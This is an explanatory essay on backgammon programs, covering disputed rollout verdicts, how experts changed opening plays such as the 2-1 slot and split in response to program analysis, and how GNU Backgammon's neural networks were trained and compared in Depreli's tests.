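A rollout also contradicted Snowie's evaluation of one of Woolsey's own cube decisions. Snowie estimated White's cubeless equity against Blue's back game at +0.601 and recommended that Blue decline a double. The rollout lowered the estimate to +0.505 and made the double an easy take. Woolsey suspected that even the rollout overestimated White's equity, because it looked only one turn ahead and Snowie played the back-game side considerably better when it looked two turns ahead.

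When a newer rollout reverses an older program's verdict, it doesn't always mean that the older program misplayed the position. *Wiggins's Boards, Blots, and Double Shots*, a page on Timothy Chow's website, uses eXtreme Gammon 2 to check a book by Norm Wiggins based on JellyFish rollouts. In the book's third position, JellyFish chose 6/5*/2, but a rollout of 5,184 games that included the cube puts that play's equity 0.124 below that of 13/10 6/5*. The same rollout's winning and gammon percentages give equities without the cube of −0.139 for JellyFish's choice and −0.202 for the other play, which makes JellyFish's choice better by 0.063. Much of the disagreement here may come from how each program allowed for the cube.

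A rollout also evaluates only the moves someone selects for it. In position 14 of the same book, eXtreme Gammon rated 13/7 9/8 best by 0.039, and Wiggins hadn't mentioned that play.

### A disputed 5-2 in 2026

Rollouts by programs far stronger than Snowie still favour different plays in some positions. Strehl published one in which Black has a checker on the bar and a 5-2 to play. Black can enter and hit with bar/20 5/3*, or enter deeper and play safer with bar/23 14/9. Strehl's largest PureTD networks rate the hit slightly higher with two or three turns of look-ahead.

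| Program running the rollout | Verdict on the hit |
|---|---|
| eXtreme Gammon | A large blunder, losing at least 0.2 |
| GNU Backgammon | Slightly worse than a play that doesn't hit |
| PureTD, three turns of look-ahead | Best by about 0.1 |

eXtreme Gammon and PureTD are at least 0.3 apart on the difference between hitting and not hitting. Luck is a very unlikely explanation, since the rollouts of Wiggins's positions had margins of less than 0.01 after 5,184 games. Wherever the truth lies, at least one of the two programs must be wrong by 0.15 or more. The choice is also between hitting and not hitting, where the errors are least likely to cancel.

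PureTD's rollout used a smaller network than the ones that first picked the hit, but they all learned by the same method and may misjudge the same positions. Like eXtreme Gammon, GNU Backgammon rates the hit as the worse play, but by a much smaller margin. Performance Ratings can't show whether the hit is correct, because eXtreme Gammon calculates them and would count the hit as a blunder.

An exact table would settle the disputed 5-2, but no table covers a position with so many checkers still in contact. A table did settle a bearoff that Zare examined, where the question was whether Black should redouble. Snowie's rollouts with the cube in play gave 0.812 for redoubling and 0.827 for waiting. The exact values were 0.815 and 0.775, so redoubling was clearly right. The rollouts overvalued waiting because Snowie, playing White, would accept a redouble on the next turn that White should decline.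 Waiting was better against Snowie, but it was a mistake against an opponent who would correctly decline even a third of the time. The 5-2 may be similar, with each program's answer right when that program plays both sides.

The programs could be tested by playing them against each other from the disputed position. Let $v(A,B)$ be Black's average score after the hit when program $A$ plays Black and program $B$ plays White. The existing rollouts estimate $v(X,X)$ for eXtreme Gammon and $v(P,P)$ for PureTD. Two mixed rollouts would add $v(P,X)$ and $v(X,P)$. If $v(P,X) > v(X,X)$, eXtreme Gammon has probably been misplaying Black's side. If $v(X,P) < v(X,X)$ as well, PureTD plays both sides better and its rollout results deserve more trust. The same test is needed after bar/23 14/9, because the error could be in the rollouts of either play.

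An expert could then search the games where the scores differ most for the moves responsible, as Schønning-Johansen did with his race. Running the rollouts with more look-ahead would also help. If eXtreme Gammon's estimate moved steadily towards PureTD's with deeper search, its shallower rollouts would be the more likely source of the error. None of these tests would reveal a mistake that both programs make at every depth.

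## How human players took over the programs' strategies

For about fifteen years before strong programs appeared, nearly all backgammon experts played an opening 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by bringing a checker down from the 13-point with the larger number and using the 1 to slot their 5-point. Slotting means putting a lone checker on a point the player hopes to make. By the mid-1990s most players had stopped slotting with these rolls because rollouts favoured a quieter play. Rollouts by later programs favoured slotting again for one of the three rolls.

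### Slotting and splitting

A player who opens with a 2-1 can slot the 5-point by playing 13/11 6/5, which leaves a blot there. The 5-point is the best point to add early because it blocks the opponent's rear checkers and makes it harder to enter from the bar. Fifteen of the opponent's 36 rolls hit the blot and send it back 20 spaces. If the opponent misses, more than three-quarters of the player's next rolls cover it. The alternative, 24/23 13/11, splits the player's two rearmost checkers. The opponent gains little by hitting them so deep in the opponent's own home board, and the split improves the player's chances of making a defensive point there. In *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls*, Robertie (2006) groups 2-1 with 4-1 and 5-1 because the other two opening rolls with a 1 (3-1 and 6-1) make a good point at once.

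Opinion on the 2-1 had changed before, according to Chuck Bower's short history in the newsletter of the Hoosier Backgammon Club (1996). Two authors of the 1920s recommended the slot, while books from around 1970 rated the split as equal or slightly better. Then Barclay Cooke, an influential author of the 1970s, dismissed the split as too dangerous. When Bill Robertie surveyed leading players in the early 1980s, almost all chose the slot.

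Tesauro dates the next change to 1992, when Robertie's article on TD-Gammon in the magazine *Inside Backgammon* included a rollout that favoured the split. A few top players tried it, had some notable tournament successes, and others followed. By 1995, Tesauro wrote, the slot had almost disappeared from tournaments. Bower gives more of the credit to Expert Backgammon, which people could run at home. One version rated the 2-1 slot 0.080 below the split, and Bower thought that more than half of all players had followed its recommendation before neural-network programs arrived. The long rollouts that Tom (chameleon) relayed in 1994 also ranked the slot last for all three rolls.

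Players' moves suggest that the slot never came that close to disappearing. Keith's *How to Play the Opening Rolls* (2006) sampled about 2,500 openings for each roll from games on the online server FIBS between 1994 and 2004. Most of the players were advanced or expert.

| Opening roll | Split | Slot |
|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | 60.1% | 35.6% |
| 4-1 | 74.5% | 20.3% |
| 5-1 | 72.8% | 23.8% |

Online players may have been slower to change than tournament experts. More than a third of them slotted with a 2-1, though this gave up little equity even by TD-Gammon's estimates. *Woolsey-Bagai Match* lists the program's equities beside Woolsey and Bagai's comments on a match they had played. With a 2-1, the split has an equity of +0.006 and the slot −0.012. With a 5-1, the figures are +0.021 for the split and −0.006 for the slot.

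In *Opening Rolls*, Woolsey (1995) summarized the results from Expert Backgammon, TD-Gammon and JellyFish. He judged slotting and splitting about equal with a 2-1, but splitting a little better with a 5-1 and clearly better with a 4-1. After a 4-1, the checker on the 9-point already gives the player many ways to make a good point next turn, so the slot adds less.

Experts had been just as sure about the opening 5-2, and all sixteen players in Robertie's survey brought two checkers down with 13/11 13/8. Splitting with 24/22 13/8 seemed reckless because the opponent could put both rear checkers on the bar by rolling a double five. But the chance of that roll is only one in 36, and in GNU Backgammon's 2006 rollouts the split came out ahead, with +0.0032 against −0.0023 for 13/11 13/8.

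People had corrected a much larger mistake without help from programs. In the 1970s many experts played an opening 5-3 by bringing two checkers down from the 13-point, because they thought the 3-point was too deep to be worth making. Phillip Martyn disagreed in a 1976 book, and most players came to agree with him during the 1980s. According to the 2006 rollouts, the old play loses 0.060, about seven times as much as slotting with a 4-1 or 5-1.

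### The 4-4 of 1988

Joe Sylvester was the highest-rated player in the world when he reached the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon. In one position he rolled 4-4 and played 8/4*(2) 11/7(2), which hit a blot, made his 4-point and used the other two 4s to make his 7-point. Three world-class commentators, Robertie, Kent Goulding and Nack Ballard, approved of the play. TD-Gammon selected the same hit but used the other two 4s for 21/17(2), moving the two rear checkers up together.

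By the usual standards, TD-Gammon's play was worse at both ends of the board. The 21-point is in the opponent's home board, so a defender can use it to enter from the bar, and players considered it a better defensive point than the 17-point. They also considered the 7-point a better block than the 11-point, where TD-Gammon left two checkers. Yet in an extensive rollout, TD-Gammon's play came out nearly 0.1 points better. Tesauro concluded that the 17-point was a much better advanced anchor than most people realised. One likely reason is that checkers there have left the opponent's home board and are much harder to trap behind a prime.

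Most experts accepted the result because they regarded TD-Gammon's rollouts as the most reliable way to analyse a checker play. But the program that chose the play also played out the rollouts. If it played positions with the 17-point better than positions with the 21-point, some of the 0.1 difference came from how it played rather than from the positions themselves.

### Race, attack and purity

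The programs also changed how people played the rest of the game. Woolsey wrote in GammOnLine in 2000 that the wild slotting of the late 1970s and 1980s did more harm than players had believed. They had also underestimated the importance of the race and the strength of ugly attacking plays, and overrated purity in building primes. The average good player's style gradually changed accordingly.

The match positions that Woolsey published in 2001 contain more specific lessons:

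- He used to spread his checkers out in the hope of making the ideal point next turn. The programs taught him to take a good point at once when he could.
- In holding games he would once have kept the strongest possible home board without a second thought. He now kept a spare checker on his 6-point, in front of the opponent's anchor, even if this meant giving up a better point.
- He used to accept many doubles when he was on the bar and facing an attack. He now declined more of them.
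- When he was behind in the race, he kept his rear checkers back and waited instead of running.

In several of these positions, Woolsey followed the lesson where Snowie's evaluation went against it. In one, he wanted to make his 11-point at once. Snowie evaluated the looser play as 0.040 better, but Woolsey's play came out 0.062 ahead in the rollout. In another, Snowie evaluated a double as an easy take, but in the rollout passing was better by 0.049 at that match score. Woolsey had learned a general rule from many of the program's decisions and sometimes applied it more consistently than the network did.

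The rollouts also supported some older ideas. Woolsey wanted to hit on his 5-point, leaving blots around his home board, and wondered whether this was "1970's thinking". Snowie rated quietly making a point above the hit, 0.612 to 0.548, but the hit scored higher in the rollout, 0.602 to 0.531.

### Did the programs favour what they played well?

In the same GammOnLine article, Woolsey asked whether the programs chose attacks and races over priming battles and back games because they played attacks and races better. If so, their rollouts would support the same choices, and people would be copying the programs' limitations along with their strengths.

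The 2-1 was a good test. When the opponent hits the slot, the player has three checkers back and is more likely to end up in a back game. The programs of the time played back games badly once the defender had hit the late shot. Woolsey thought the slot and the split were so close in value that this weakness might be enough to make the programs rank the wrong play first.

A small evaluation error could account for the whole gap TD-Gammon found between the slot and the alternative. It rated the slot 0.018 lower, and the opponent hits the slot on 15 of 36 rolls. To produce that gap, a program would have to undervalue the slotter's position after a hit by an average of 0.018 ÷ (15/36), or about 0.043. Evaluations by programs of that period could differ by 0.1 on simpler positions.

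Snowie 4, released in 2002, was much stronger in back games and in battles between primes. Silver reported in *Snowie 4* that the program preferred the 2-1 slot at almost every match score, except when a player particularly needed to avoid losing a gammon. It also slotted so often in other positions that a friend of Silver's called it the "Mad Slotter" and predicted that it would bring back much of the 1980s style.

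The return was only partial. In one early position from a 2001 final, the player could cover a slotted 5-point with 6/5 and had a 2 left to play. Snowie 3's rollout favoured 13/11, bringing down another checker, over the split, 24/22, by 0.034, but Snowie 4's rollout put the split ahead by 0.031. Snowie 4's evaluations were also sometimes wrong. In another position, it rated moving up the rearmost checker 0.125 better than the play a tournament finalist had chosen. Silver noticed that moving up left fewer rolls for reaching a key defensive point, and a rollout put it 0.079 behind the finalist's play.

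Later rollouts confirmed the new verdict on the opening 2-1. The table combines Bower's figures from the Hoosier Backgammon Club newsletter, TD-Gammon's figures, the results of extensive rollouts that Cattanach (2000) posted online, and GNU Backgammon's figures from *Rollouts of Opening Moves*.

| Source of the 2-1 figures | Split | Slot | Split's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Backgammon 1.61 | −0.001 | −0.081 | 0.080 |
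| Expert Backgammon 2.1 | −0.006 | −0.040 | 0.034 |
| JellyFish 1.0, no look-ahead | +0.001 | −0.033 | 0.034 |
| JellyFish 2.0, one turn of look-ahead | 0.000 | −0.009 | 0.009 |
| TD-Gammon | +0.006 | −0.012 | 0.018 |
| Cattanach, 2000 | +0.001 | −0.011 | 0.012 |
| GNU Backgammon, 2006 | +0.0045 | +0.0088 | −0.0043 |

GNU Backgammon's margin is tiny, but at least three times its standard error. Keith wrote that by 2006 most experts favoured the slot again. The Gammon Press reports that the latest version of eXtreme Gammon also rates the slot higher, and that rollouts support this.

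The split's value hardly changed from one program to the next, while the slot's rose by 0.09. Bower thought the programs had learned to avoid losing gammons after a hit and to win more games from a single point deep in the opponent's board. His figures suggest that the extra wins mattered more. Between the first version of Expert Backgammon and JellyFish 2.0, the slotter's chance of winning rose from 47.7% to 50.2%, which accounts for 0.050 of the 0.072 gain in equity.

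The slot also gained ground with the other two rolls:

| Roll | Split's lead in older figures | Split's lead in 2006 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | 0.018 (TD-Gammon) | −0.004 | 0.022 |
| 4-1 | 0.031 (Cattanach) | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| 5-1 | 0.027 (TD-Gammon) | 0.009 | 0.018 |

The older figures come from different rollouts and are less precise, so the close agreement may be partly luck. Still, a fall of about 0.02 for all three rolls is what one would expect if the older programs misplayed the positions that follow a slot. Woolsey's suspicion was probably right about the slot, although these figures don't separate the effect of back games from that of everything else that can happen after a hit. At least part of the change in style has held up, since the split is still ahead with a 4-1 and a 5-1, and the new way of playing a 5-2 has also survived. Keith thought that stronger programs might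 one day prefer the slot with a 4-1.

The choice also depends on the match score. In GNU Backgammon's rollouts, the 2-1 slot wins 50.58% of games and the split 49.96%, but the slot also loses a gammon about one percentage point more often. The slot is clearly better when gammons don't count and worse when losing one would be especially damaging. The rollouts in eXtreme Gammon's opening book, which include the cube, differ sharply even between neighbouring scores. The split is 0.030 behind the best play in *Opening at 3 away*, where one player needs three points and the other needs one, but the slot is 0.034 behind in *Opening at 4 away*, where they need four and one.

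By the 2006 figures, the original change was worth very little in the opening itself. Each of the three rolls starts one game in 15, and a given player moves first in half of those games, so that player opens with each roll once in 30 games. Switching from slots to splits gains 0.0087 points with a 4-1 and with a 5-1 but loses 0.0043 with a 2-1. The net gain is (0.0087 + 0.0087 − 0.0043) ÷ 30, or about 0.0004 points per game, which adds up to one point in roughly 2,300 games.

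Players could easily lose more than that by applying the lesson too widely. According to The Gammon Press, many concluded that slotting was nearly always wrong and began to miss strong slots later in the game. In its example, slotting is right by a wide margin. Black has a 2-1 to play with badly stacked checkers, against a strong home board. Splitting the rear checkers invites an attack and raises Black's risk of losing a gammon from about 20% to 28%. Those extra gammons lose 0.08 points, so the split would have to win at least four percentage points more games to compensate, and nothing in the position suggests that it could. The quiet 13/10 leaves 5 shots instead of the slot's 13, but gives Black little chance of building a blockade in time.

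### Studying by the size of mistakes

A player who copies a few opening moves can easily draw the wrong general rule from them. Players can learn more broadly from programs that analyse whole matches. In *Using the Bots*, Woolsey (2000) described his routine with Snowie, which took 10 to 20 minutes to analyse a seven-point match. He checked the mistakes it listed and also went through all the other moves, including difficult ones he had got right.

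Woolsey paid as much attention to the size of a mistake as to the program's first choice. If Snowie rated his move 0.020 below its first choice and he still preferred his own, he felt free to disagree. If the difference was 0.150, he could be fairly sure he was wrong, and he tried to work out why. Some players checked much more thoroughly. Paul Weaver ran a laptop for over a week to roll out positions from a single match against Woolsey.

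The size of a mistake can be misleading when a double is likely. In one of Woolsey's positions, a timid play lost 0.151 with the cube in the middle but only 0.075 if the player already owned it, although the winning and gammon chances were the same. With the cube in the middle, Snowie predicted that the opponent would double and the player would accept, so the mistake counted at twice the stake. In a five-point match, the loss ranged from 0.196 when the player led 1–0 to zero at 2–1, where Snowie predicted a double and a pass after either play. The larger figures fairly measure what the mistake loses at that score, but they are a poor guide to how bad the same idea would be in a similar position.

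Programs can also add up a player's mistakes over hundreds of matches. For *Mistake, errors and statistics* (2024), Madsen had GNU Backgammon analyse 39,690 positions from 343 of Madsen's online matches, looking four turns ahead. The analysis took about three days and found 4,120 mistakes by Madsen and 5,340 by the opponents. Madsen's average cube mistake was more than twice as large as the average checker-play mistake, but checker-play mistakes were so much more common that they lost more in total. About half of the checker-play loss came from blunders of 0.1 or more. Madsen also doubled too early and accepted too many doubles. Madsen then drew up a study plan that began with checker-play blunders in common positions.

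Some of these mistakes may have made a profit, because error rates measure play against an opponent who responds correctly, and Madsen's opponents included beginners. Madsen doubled 39 times in positions that were too good to double, where playing on for a gammon was worth more than the point from a pass. These doubles lost an average of 0.13. But eight opponents wrongly accepted, losing an average of 0.75 each, which gained Madsen 0.15 per double over all 39. This is slightly more than the doubles lost, though the sample is small.

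The Backgammon Masters Awarding Body bases its titles on PR, which now gives players a further reason to study this way. Woolsey thought that the average tournament player had improved sharply once JellyFish went on sale, but the experts' improvement is harder to measure. In 1996, Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best humans lost 0.005 to 0.006 points per move, or a PR of 2.5 to 3, which is close to today's threshold for the highest title. But their estimate covered only checker play, and they graded moves by TD-Gammon's rollouts. In the 1998 match against TD-Gammon, Malcolm Davis's checker play lost 0.183 points per game, again according to rollouts. If a game has about 20 real decisions, that is a PR of about 4.6 before counting any cube mistakes, but this figure comes from one player in one match.

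A fair comparison would use one modern program to grade recorded matches from each decade. Even this would probably overrate recent players, since many of them learned from the same program and would share some of its mistakes.

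## JellyFish, Snowie, GNU Backgammon and eXtreme Gammon: building rollout results into the programs

Programmers used rollouts to correct their programs, much as players used them to correct their own play. The programmer collects positions that the network seems to misjudge, rolls them out, trains the network on the results and repeats the process with the improved program.

*Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?*, a summary of tests by Michael Depreli, gives the dates of the main commercial programs. Fredrik Dahl developed JellyFish in 1995, Olivier Egger and Johannes Levermann Snowie in 1998, and Xavier Dufaure de Citres eXtreme Gammon in 2009. Volunteers began writing GNU Backgammon in about 1998 and discussed their work on a public mailing list, so outsiders know much more about its training than about eXtreme Gammon's.

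### JellyFish and Snowie

TD-Gammon never went on sale, so JellyFish was the first strong neural-network program that most players could use. Once computers were fast enough for it to look two turns ahead, Malcolm Davis challenged two of the world's top players, Nack Ballard and Mike Senkiewicz, to play it for large stakes. Woolsey, who helped organise the match, described it in GammOnLine. Each man played 300 games in the summer of 1997. They sat at an ordinary board and rolled the dice by hand, while one helper moved JellyFish's checkers and another typed the rolls and plays into the computer. Ballard won 58 points and Senkiewicz lost 58, so JellyFish broke even over the 600 games.

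The average result has a 95% margin of about 0.24 points per game, by the calculation used for TD-Gammon's series. The match couldn't show whether JellyFish was slightly better or slightly worse than its opponents, but it made a large difference unlikely. It was more than twice as long as TD-Gammon's four series against experts combined. The gap between the two humans may well have been luck, since two equally good players would finish at least 116 points apart about one time in nine.

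Snowie played about as well as JellyFish, but the two programs had nearly opposite weaknesses when they didn't look ahead. In one position with a double 1 to play, JellyFish made a defensive point, which was unnecessary because White's home board was about to collapse. Snowie correctly played 9/7(2). In another, Snowie made its 1-point, while JellyFish correctly brought a rear checker out and hit with 22/17 5/1*. Each program corrected its mistake when it looked two turns ahead. Woolsey thought the difference came from the inputs the programmers had chosen.

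When look-ahead changes a program's choice of move, the network has probably misjudged at least one of the positions. The program can detect such changes without an expert, and GNU Backgammon's developers eventually based the network's training on them.

### Inside GNU Backgammon

GNU Backgammon sorts positions into types and evaluates each type differently. The table gives the share of evaluations in each type when the program played on FIBS. The figures come from a history of the program by Øystein Schønning-Johansen, who then signed his messages Johansen. Joseph Heled, who trained most of the networks, reproduced and corrected that history in *GNU Backgammon overview/background* (Heled, 2003).

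| Type of position | What it covers | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | The two sides can still hit each other | Contact network | 79% |
| Crashed | Contact remains, but one side has few useful checkers left | Crashed network | 8% |
| Race | The two sides have passed each other | Race network | 7% |
| Bearoff | Endgames that the tables cover | Database | 6% |

Earlier in the same thread, Johansen (2003) defined "few useful checkers" as six or fewer, not counting those borne off or stuck on the player's 1- and 2-points. According to Strehl, each network has one hidden layer and about 30,000 weights, nearly four times as many as Tesauro's network with 40 hidden units.

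The program's source code lists the inputs. In Debian's *eval.c*, from a 2008 version, the contact and crashed networks each have 250 inputs, 125 for each side. Of these 125, 100 describe the raw board, with four inputs for each point and four for the bar. People designed the other 25, and a comment in the code refers readers to Berliner for most of them. These 25 include the number of rolls that hit a blot, the average number of spaces the opponent would lose from hits, and how far the players are from breaking contact. Several measure how well a blockade works. If $n$ of the 36 rolls let an opposing checker escape, one input is

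$$c = 1 - \frac{n}{36}$$

and another is $c^2$. With 18 escaping rolls, the two inputs are 0.50 and 0.25. With 9, they are 0.75 and 0.56. The square rises faster as the blockade gets stronger, which makes it easier for the network to learn that the last few escaping rolls matter most. Concepts from BKG therefore survived in GNU Backgammon, although training now decided how much each one counted.

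Of the race network's 214 inputs, 14 for each side show how many checkers the player has borne off, with one input for each number from 1 to 14. Johansen remembered asking Heled why this helped and hearing, "I don't know, but it works!" Heled later explained it as an extension of Tesauro's method of using several inputs for the checkers on one point. An independent programmer tried a similar set of inputs in *Player 3.1* (2012), and the error rate of that program's race network fell from 2.67 to 2.08.

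The program also has a small pruning network for each of the three types. Heled's first one had only five hidden units, so it was very fast. During a search, the pruning network discards moves that look poor, so the full network scores only the rest.

Endgame positions don't need a network. The program's manual, Anthon, in *GNU Backgammon Manual V1.00.0*, describes two kinds of bearoff database. A one-sided database considers one player's checkers at a time. Fifteen or fewer checkers can stand on the six home points in 54,264 ways, and for each arrangement the table gives the chance of finishing in one roll, two rolls and so on. Let $a_n$ be the chance that the player about to roll needs $n$ rolls, and $b_m$ the chance that the opponent needs $m$. The player wins whenever the opponent needs at least as many rolls:

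$$P(\text{win}) = \sum_n a_n \sum_{m \ge n} b_m$$

For example, suppose the player needs two rolls 70% of the time and three rolls 30% of the time, while the opponent needs two rolls 40% of the time and three rolls 60%. The player wins with probability 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88.

A one-sided bearoff database is slightly inexact, because the best way to bear off can depend on how close the opponent is to finishing. A two-sided database avoids the problem by storing a value for every pair of arrangements, but it grows much faster. With at most six checkers a side, there are 924 arrangements for each player and 924² = 853,776 pairs.

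### What splitting the networks repaired, and what it broke

The program's first networks learned by temporal-difference self-play, as TD-Gammon had. They reached a rating of about 1630 on FIBS, which Johansen considered an intermediate standard. The networks' evaluations were also inconsistent with each other. When the program was ahead in the race, it sometimes failed to break contact. In some races it didn't bring its last checkers home, because the race network estimated a higher chance of winning than the bearoff database did.

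These are Berliner's edge effects again. Suppose breaking contact is really worth +0.50 and staying in contact +0.45. If the race network's estimate is 0.04 too low and the contact network's is 0.04 too high, the program compares +0.46 with +0.49 and stays. (The numbers are invented.)

Heled then tried a separate network for back games and priming battles. Its evaluations were even less consistent with the contact network's, and the problems it caused outweighed its benefits, so he dropped it.

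The split between contact and crashed positions, in late 2001, worked much better. A game seldom goes from contact to crashed and back again, so the program switches networks less often. Johansen thought the new version outplayed JellyFish in most positions. Oddly, it still played crashed positions badly, and most of the improvement was in ordinary contact positions. Heled (2002), in *Wildly different evaluations by CRASHED network*, thought the new network evaluated crashed positions better than the old one had, but also pointed out that the contact network no longer had to learn them.

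Montgomery (2002), writing in the same thread, thought the crashed category was poorly defined because it combined positions where the player's own board had collapsed with positions where the opponent's had. The two require completely different play, so Montgomery suggested a network for each. A specialised network helps only if its positions have something in common, and every new category adds borders where errors may not cancel.

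### Training on the program's own mistakes

Heled replaced self-play training with supervised training, in which the network learns from a fixed set of positions with known target values. He first added positions he had seen the program misplay, and then random positions from self-play. The program rolled out each one 576 times without look-ahead. The training program compared the network's outputs with the rollout results and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. It went through the set many times in random order and gradually lowered the learning rate.

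Rollout targets depend much less on the luck of a single roll than temporal-difference targets do. Without variance reduction, a 576-game rollout still has a standard error of about 0.06, but the network can average out much of this error across similar positions.

By about 2002, Heled was looking for mistakes in moves instead of single evaluations. Øystein Schønning-Johansen (2020) later set out the method for volunteers who wanted to resume the work:

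1. The program plays itself. At every turn, it compares the move it would choose without look-ahead with the one it would choose after looking two turns ahead.
2. If the moves differ, it saves the two positions they lead to.
3. It rolls out all the saved positions.
4. The developers train a new network on the results and check that it is stronger. They can then start again from step 1.

Comparing two moves finds the errors that matter most for checker play, which are those that don't cancel between the resulting positions. Training on both positions teaches the network the difference between them.

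In practice, the third step often took less computation. Johansen's history describes rollouts at this stage too, but Heled (2013) recalled "many iterations" using evaluations with two turns of look-ahead and no rollouts. In the same exchange, Philippe Michel explained that rolling out the whole training set was not feasible on the computers of the early 2000s. The network therefore learned to reproduce, without look-ahead, the evaluations its predecessor made by looking two turns ahead. This can repair many tactical mistakes, but an error shared by a whole family of positions remains after look-ahead and is carried into the new targets.

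Rollouts still decided which network was better. It might take millions of games to show a significant difference between two good networks, so volunteers collected positions from online games and rolled them out. Johansen guessed that they had rolled out about half a million. A new network counted as an improvement if it lost less equity on these reference positions. Heled (2012) stressed that he never trained on them, so they could serve as an "impartial" arbiter between networks. The rollout results could still contain the program's own mistakes. In *The status of gnubg?*, Heled (2020) advised rolling the positions out again whenever the player improved. He had also trained networks for two other games by gradually adding misplayed positions, and again found this the best way to strengthen a player.

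The method works poorly for skills the program lacks completely. Heled couldn't train a good network for containing a hit checker. *bug in 3 ply equities* (Johansen, 2003) quotes a message in which he suspected a "chicken-and-egg problem". A program that can't contain the checker undervalues such positions in its rollouts, and the next network learns the same error when it is trained on the results.

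### Michel's repairs of 2012

When computers became fast enough, Michel retrained the networks. *Alternative weights files and call for benchmarkers (long)* (Michel, 2012) describes the work in detail. Michel started with the crashed network, whose estimates could change by more than 4.0 between three and four turns of look-ahead in the worst cases. Michel first trained it on the average of the two estimates, and then on rollouts of 1,296 games without look-ahead. The table shows the total errors on the reference positions, where lower is better.

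| Crashed network | Checker-play error | Cube error |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 771 | 1,088 |
| Averaged look-ahead, first round | 747 | 753 |
| Averaged look-ahead, second round | 741 | 776 |
| Averaged look-ahead, third round | 753 | 787 |
| Full rollouts | 766 | 514 |
| Full rollouts and new containment positions | 730s | not reported |

Averaging the two estimates helped only at first. When Michel rolled out some of the worst positions, the result often fell outside the range between the estimates, so no average of them could be right. Full rollouts reduced the cube error by about a third but did little for checker play. This makes sense if rollouts mainly corrected errors shared by many similar positions, which harm cube decisions more than checker play.

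Michel supplied the containment positions after players reported that the program was bad at rolling a prime home, which means moving it forward point by point to keep a checker trapped. The program stacked its checkers in strange places instead. Michel played out such positions and checked which moves the program ranked highest. If those moves looked wrong, Michel added the resulting positions to the training data, along with the position after a better move. The 700 to 800 new positions were a tiny part of that data, but they reduced the checker-play error from 766 to the 730s. The program could work out values for these positions once someone had supplied them, but it had not found enough of them by itself.

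Michel also noticed that one group of containment positions in the existing data had about 1,500 with the containing player to roll and only 30 with the escaping player to roll. Collecting positions by disagreement probably caused this, since the containing player has far more decisions to get wrong. But looking ahead an odd number of turns ends with the other player to roll, so the network had to score positions from the side it had little training on. Michel added a copy of every training position with the other player to roll. In races, this slightly improved play without look-ahead and greatly improved play with one turn of look-ahead.

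The combined contact and crashed data contained 1.8 million positions, and rolling each one out 1,296 times would take more than two billion games. To save time, Michel first played 324 games per position and stopped each game after eight turns, then later ran full rollouts. Heled was willing to believe the new networks were better, but in early 2013 he had not seen a long enough match between old and new to prove it.

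Adding more positions doesn't always help. A message from Tikuisis (2020) includes a developer's recollection that new positions had eventually started to hurt the network. In the same thread, Michel (2020) wrote that the current networks still dated from 2012, and that a real improvement would require changing the inputs, network structure, training data or training method. The program's first rating was 1630, and the 2013 manual puts it at around 2100 on FIBS, among the top five of more than 6,000 rated players. Look-ahead also contributed to that rise.

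### eXtreme Gammon and Roller

eXtreme Gammon's training is undocumented. The program is closed-source, and Strehl reports that no public account explains how Dufaure de Citres trained it. Nobody outside can tell whether its network learned from self-play, from rollouts or from both.

Its Roller settings are better documented. They run a short rollout when the program needs to make a decision, instead of using the results only to train a network. *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?* describes two of them, as they stood in 2010:

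- Roller plays 3,600 games and stops each one after six turns. It looks one turn ahead for the first two cube decisions and not at all for anything else.
- Roller+ plays only 360 games and stops after seven turns, but it uses variance reduction. It looks one turn ahead for all cube decisions and for the first two checker plays.

Tesauro and Galperin had chosen moves by truncated rollout in much the same way in 1996, but they used IBM supercomputers, whereas by 2010 players could do it on home computers. Roller+ made fewer errors than Roller even though it used a tenth as many games, probably because of its variance reduction and stronger early play.

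Dufaure de Citres said that a still stronger setting, Roller++, was generally about as good as a full rollout. Michel doubted this would hold for GNU Backgammon, because its estimates weren't accurate enough at the point where the games stopped.

### Depreli's comparisons

Depreli's tests measured how much this work had improved the programs. For the 2005 test, he had Snowie 3.2 and GNU Backgammon 0.12 play 500 games against each other, both looking two turns ahead. The programs analysed every position, and he later added JellyFish and newer versions of the other two. He kept the 626 positions where a program disagreed with the others and made an error larger than 0.029. He took the correct answers from rollouts by Snowie 3.2, or by Snowie 4 in difficult cases. Each program's total is the equity it would have lost over all these decisions.

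| 2005 test | Checker play | Cube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Backgammon 0.14 | 8.175 | 2.834 | 11.009 |
| Snowie 4 | 8.744 | 3.787 | 12.531 |
| GNU Backgammon 0.12 | 10.571 | 3.959 | 14.530 |
| Snowie 3 | 14.292 | 5.964 | 20.256 |
| JellyFish 3.5 | 20.109 | 8.565 | 28.674 |

GNU Backgammon's total fell by 24% between versions 0.12 and 0.14, while Heled was training it on disagreements between moves. The answers came from a rival program rather than from GNU Backgammon itself. Wiggins's *Boards, Blots, and Double Shots* mentions a head-to-head competition that Torsten Schoop ran in 2007, in which GNU Backgammon also did best and JellyFish was clearly the weakest.

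For the 2010 test, Snowie 4 and GNU Backgammon 0.14 played another 500 games. Four programs analysed them, including eXtreme Gammon and Frank Berger's BGBlitz. This time Depreli kept every disagreement, however small, which gave 4,903 checker plays and cube decisions. Volunteers rolled out each one for up to 1,296 games, with GNU Backgammon set to look two turns ahead. In 2012 another group, including Dufaure de Citres, published new totals for eXtreme Gammon based on stronger rollouts. The group ran each rollout with eXtreme Gammon 2 for at least 1,296 games, continuing until the error was below 0.005.

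| Program and setting | Total, 2010 answers | Total, 2012 answers |
|---|---|---|
| eXtreme Gammon 2, Roller++ | – | 4.232 |
| GNU Backgammon's 2010 rollouts | used as the answers | 6.339 |
| eXtreme Gammon 2, Roller+ | – | 6.608 |
| eXtreme Gammon 1, Roller+ | 16.354 | 13.303 |
| eXtreme Gammon 2, two turns | – | 16.316 |
| eXtreme Gammon 1, two turns | 35.689 | 31.228 |
| GNU Backgammon 0.14, two turns | 42.417 | – |
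| Snowie 4, two turns | 45.003 | – |
| BGBlitz, two turns | 66.568 | – |

Maik Stiebler converted the 2010 totals into error rates, which imply about 38,500 decisions over the 500 games. With that many decisions, GNU Backgammon's total error of 42.417 corresponds to a PR of about 0.55, close to the 0.51 that Strehl measured in 2026. In the 2010 test, GNU Backgammon's checker play improved when it looked three turns ahead instead of two, but its cube errors nearly doubled, from 9.170 to 17.834. Michel later reduced this weakness.

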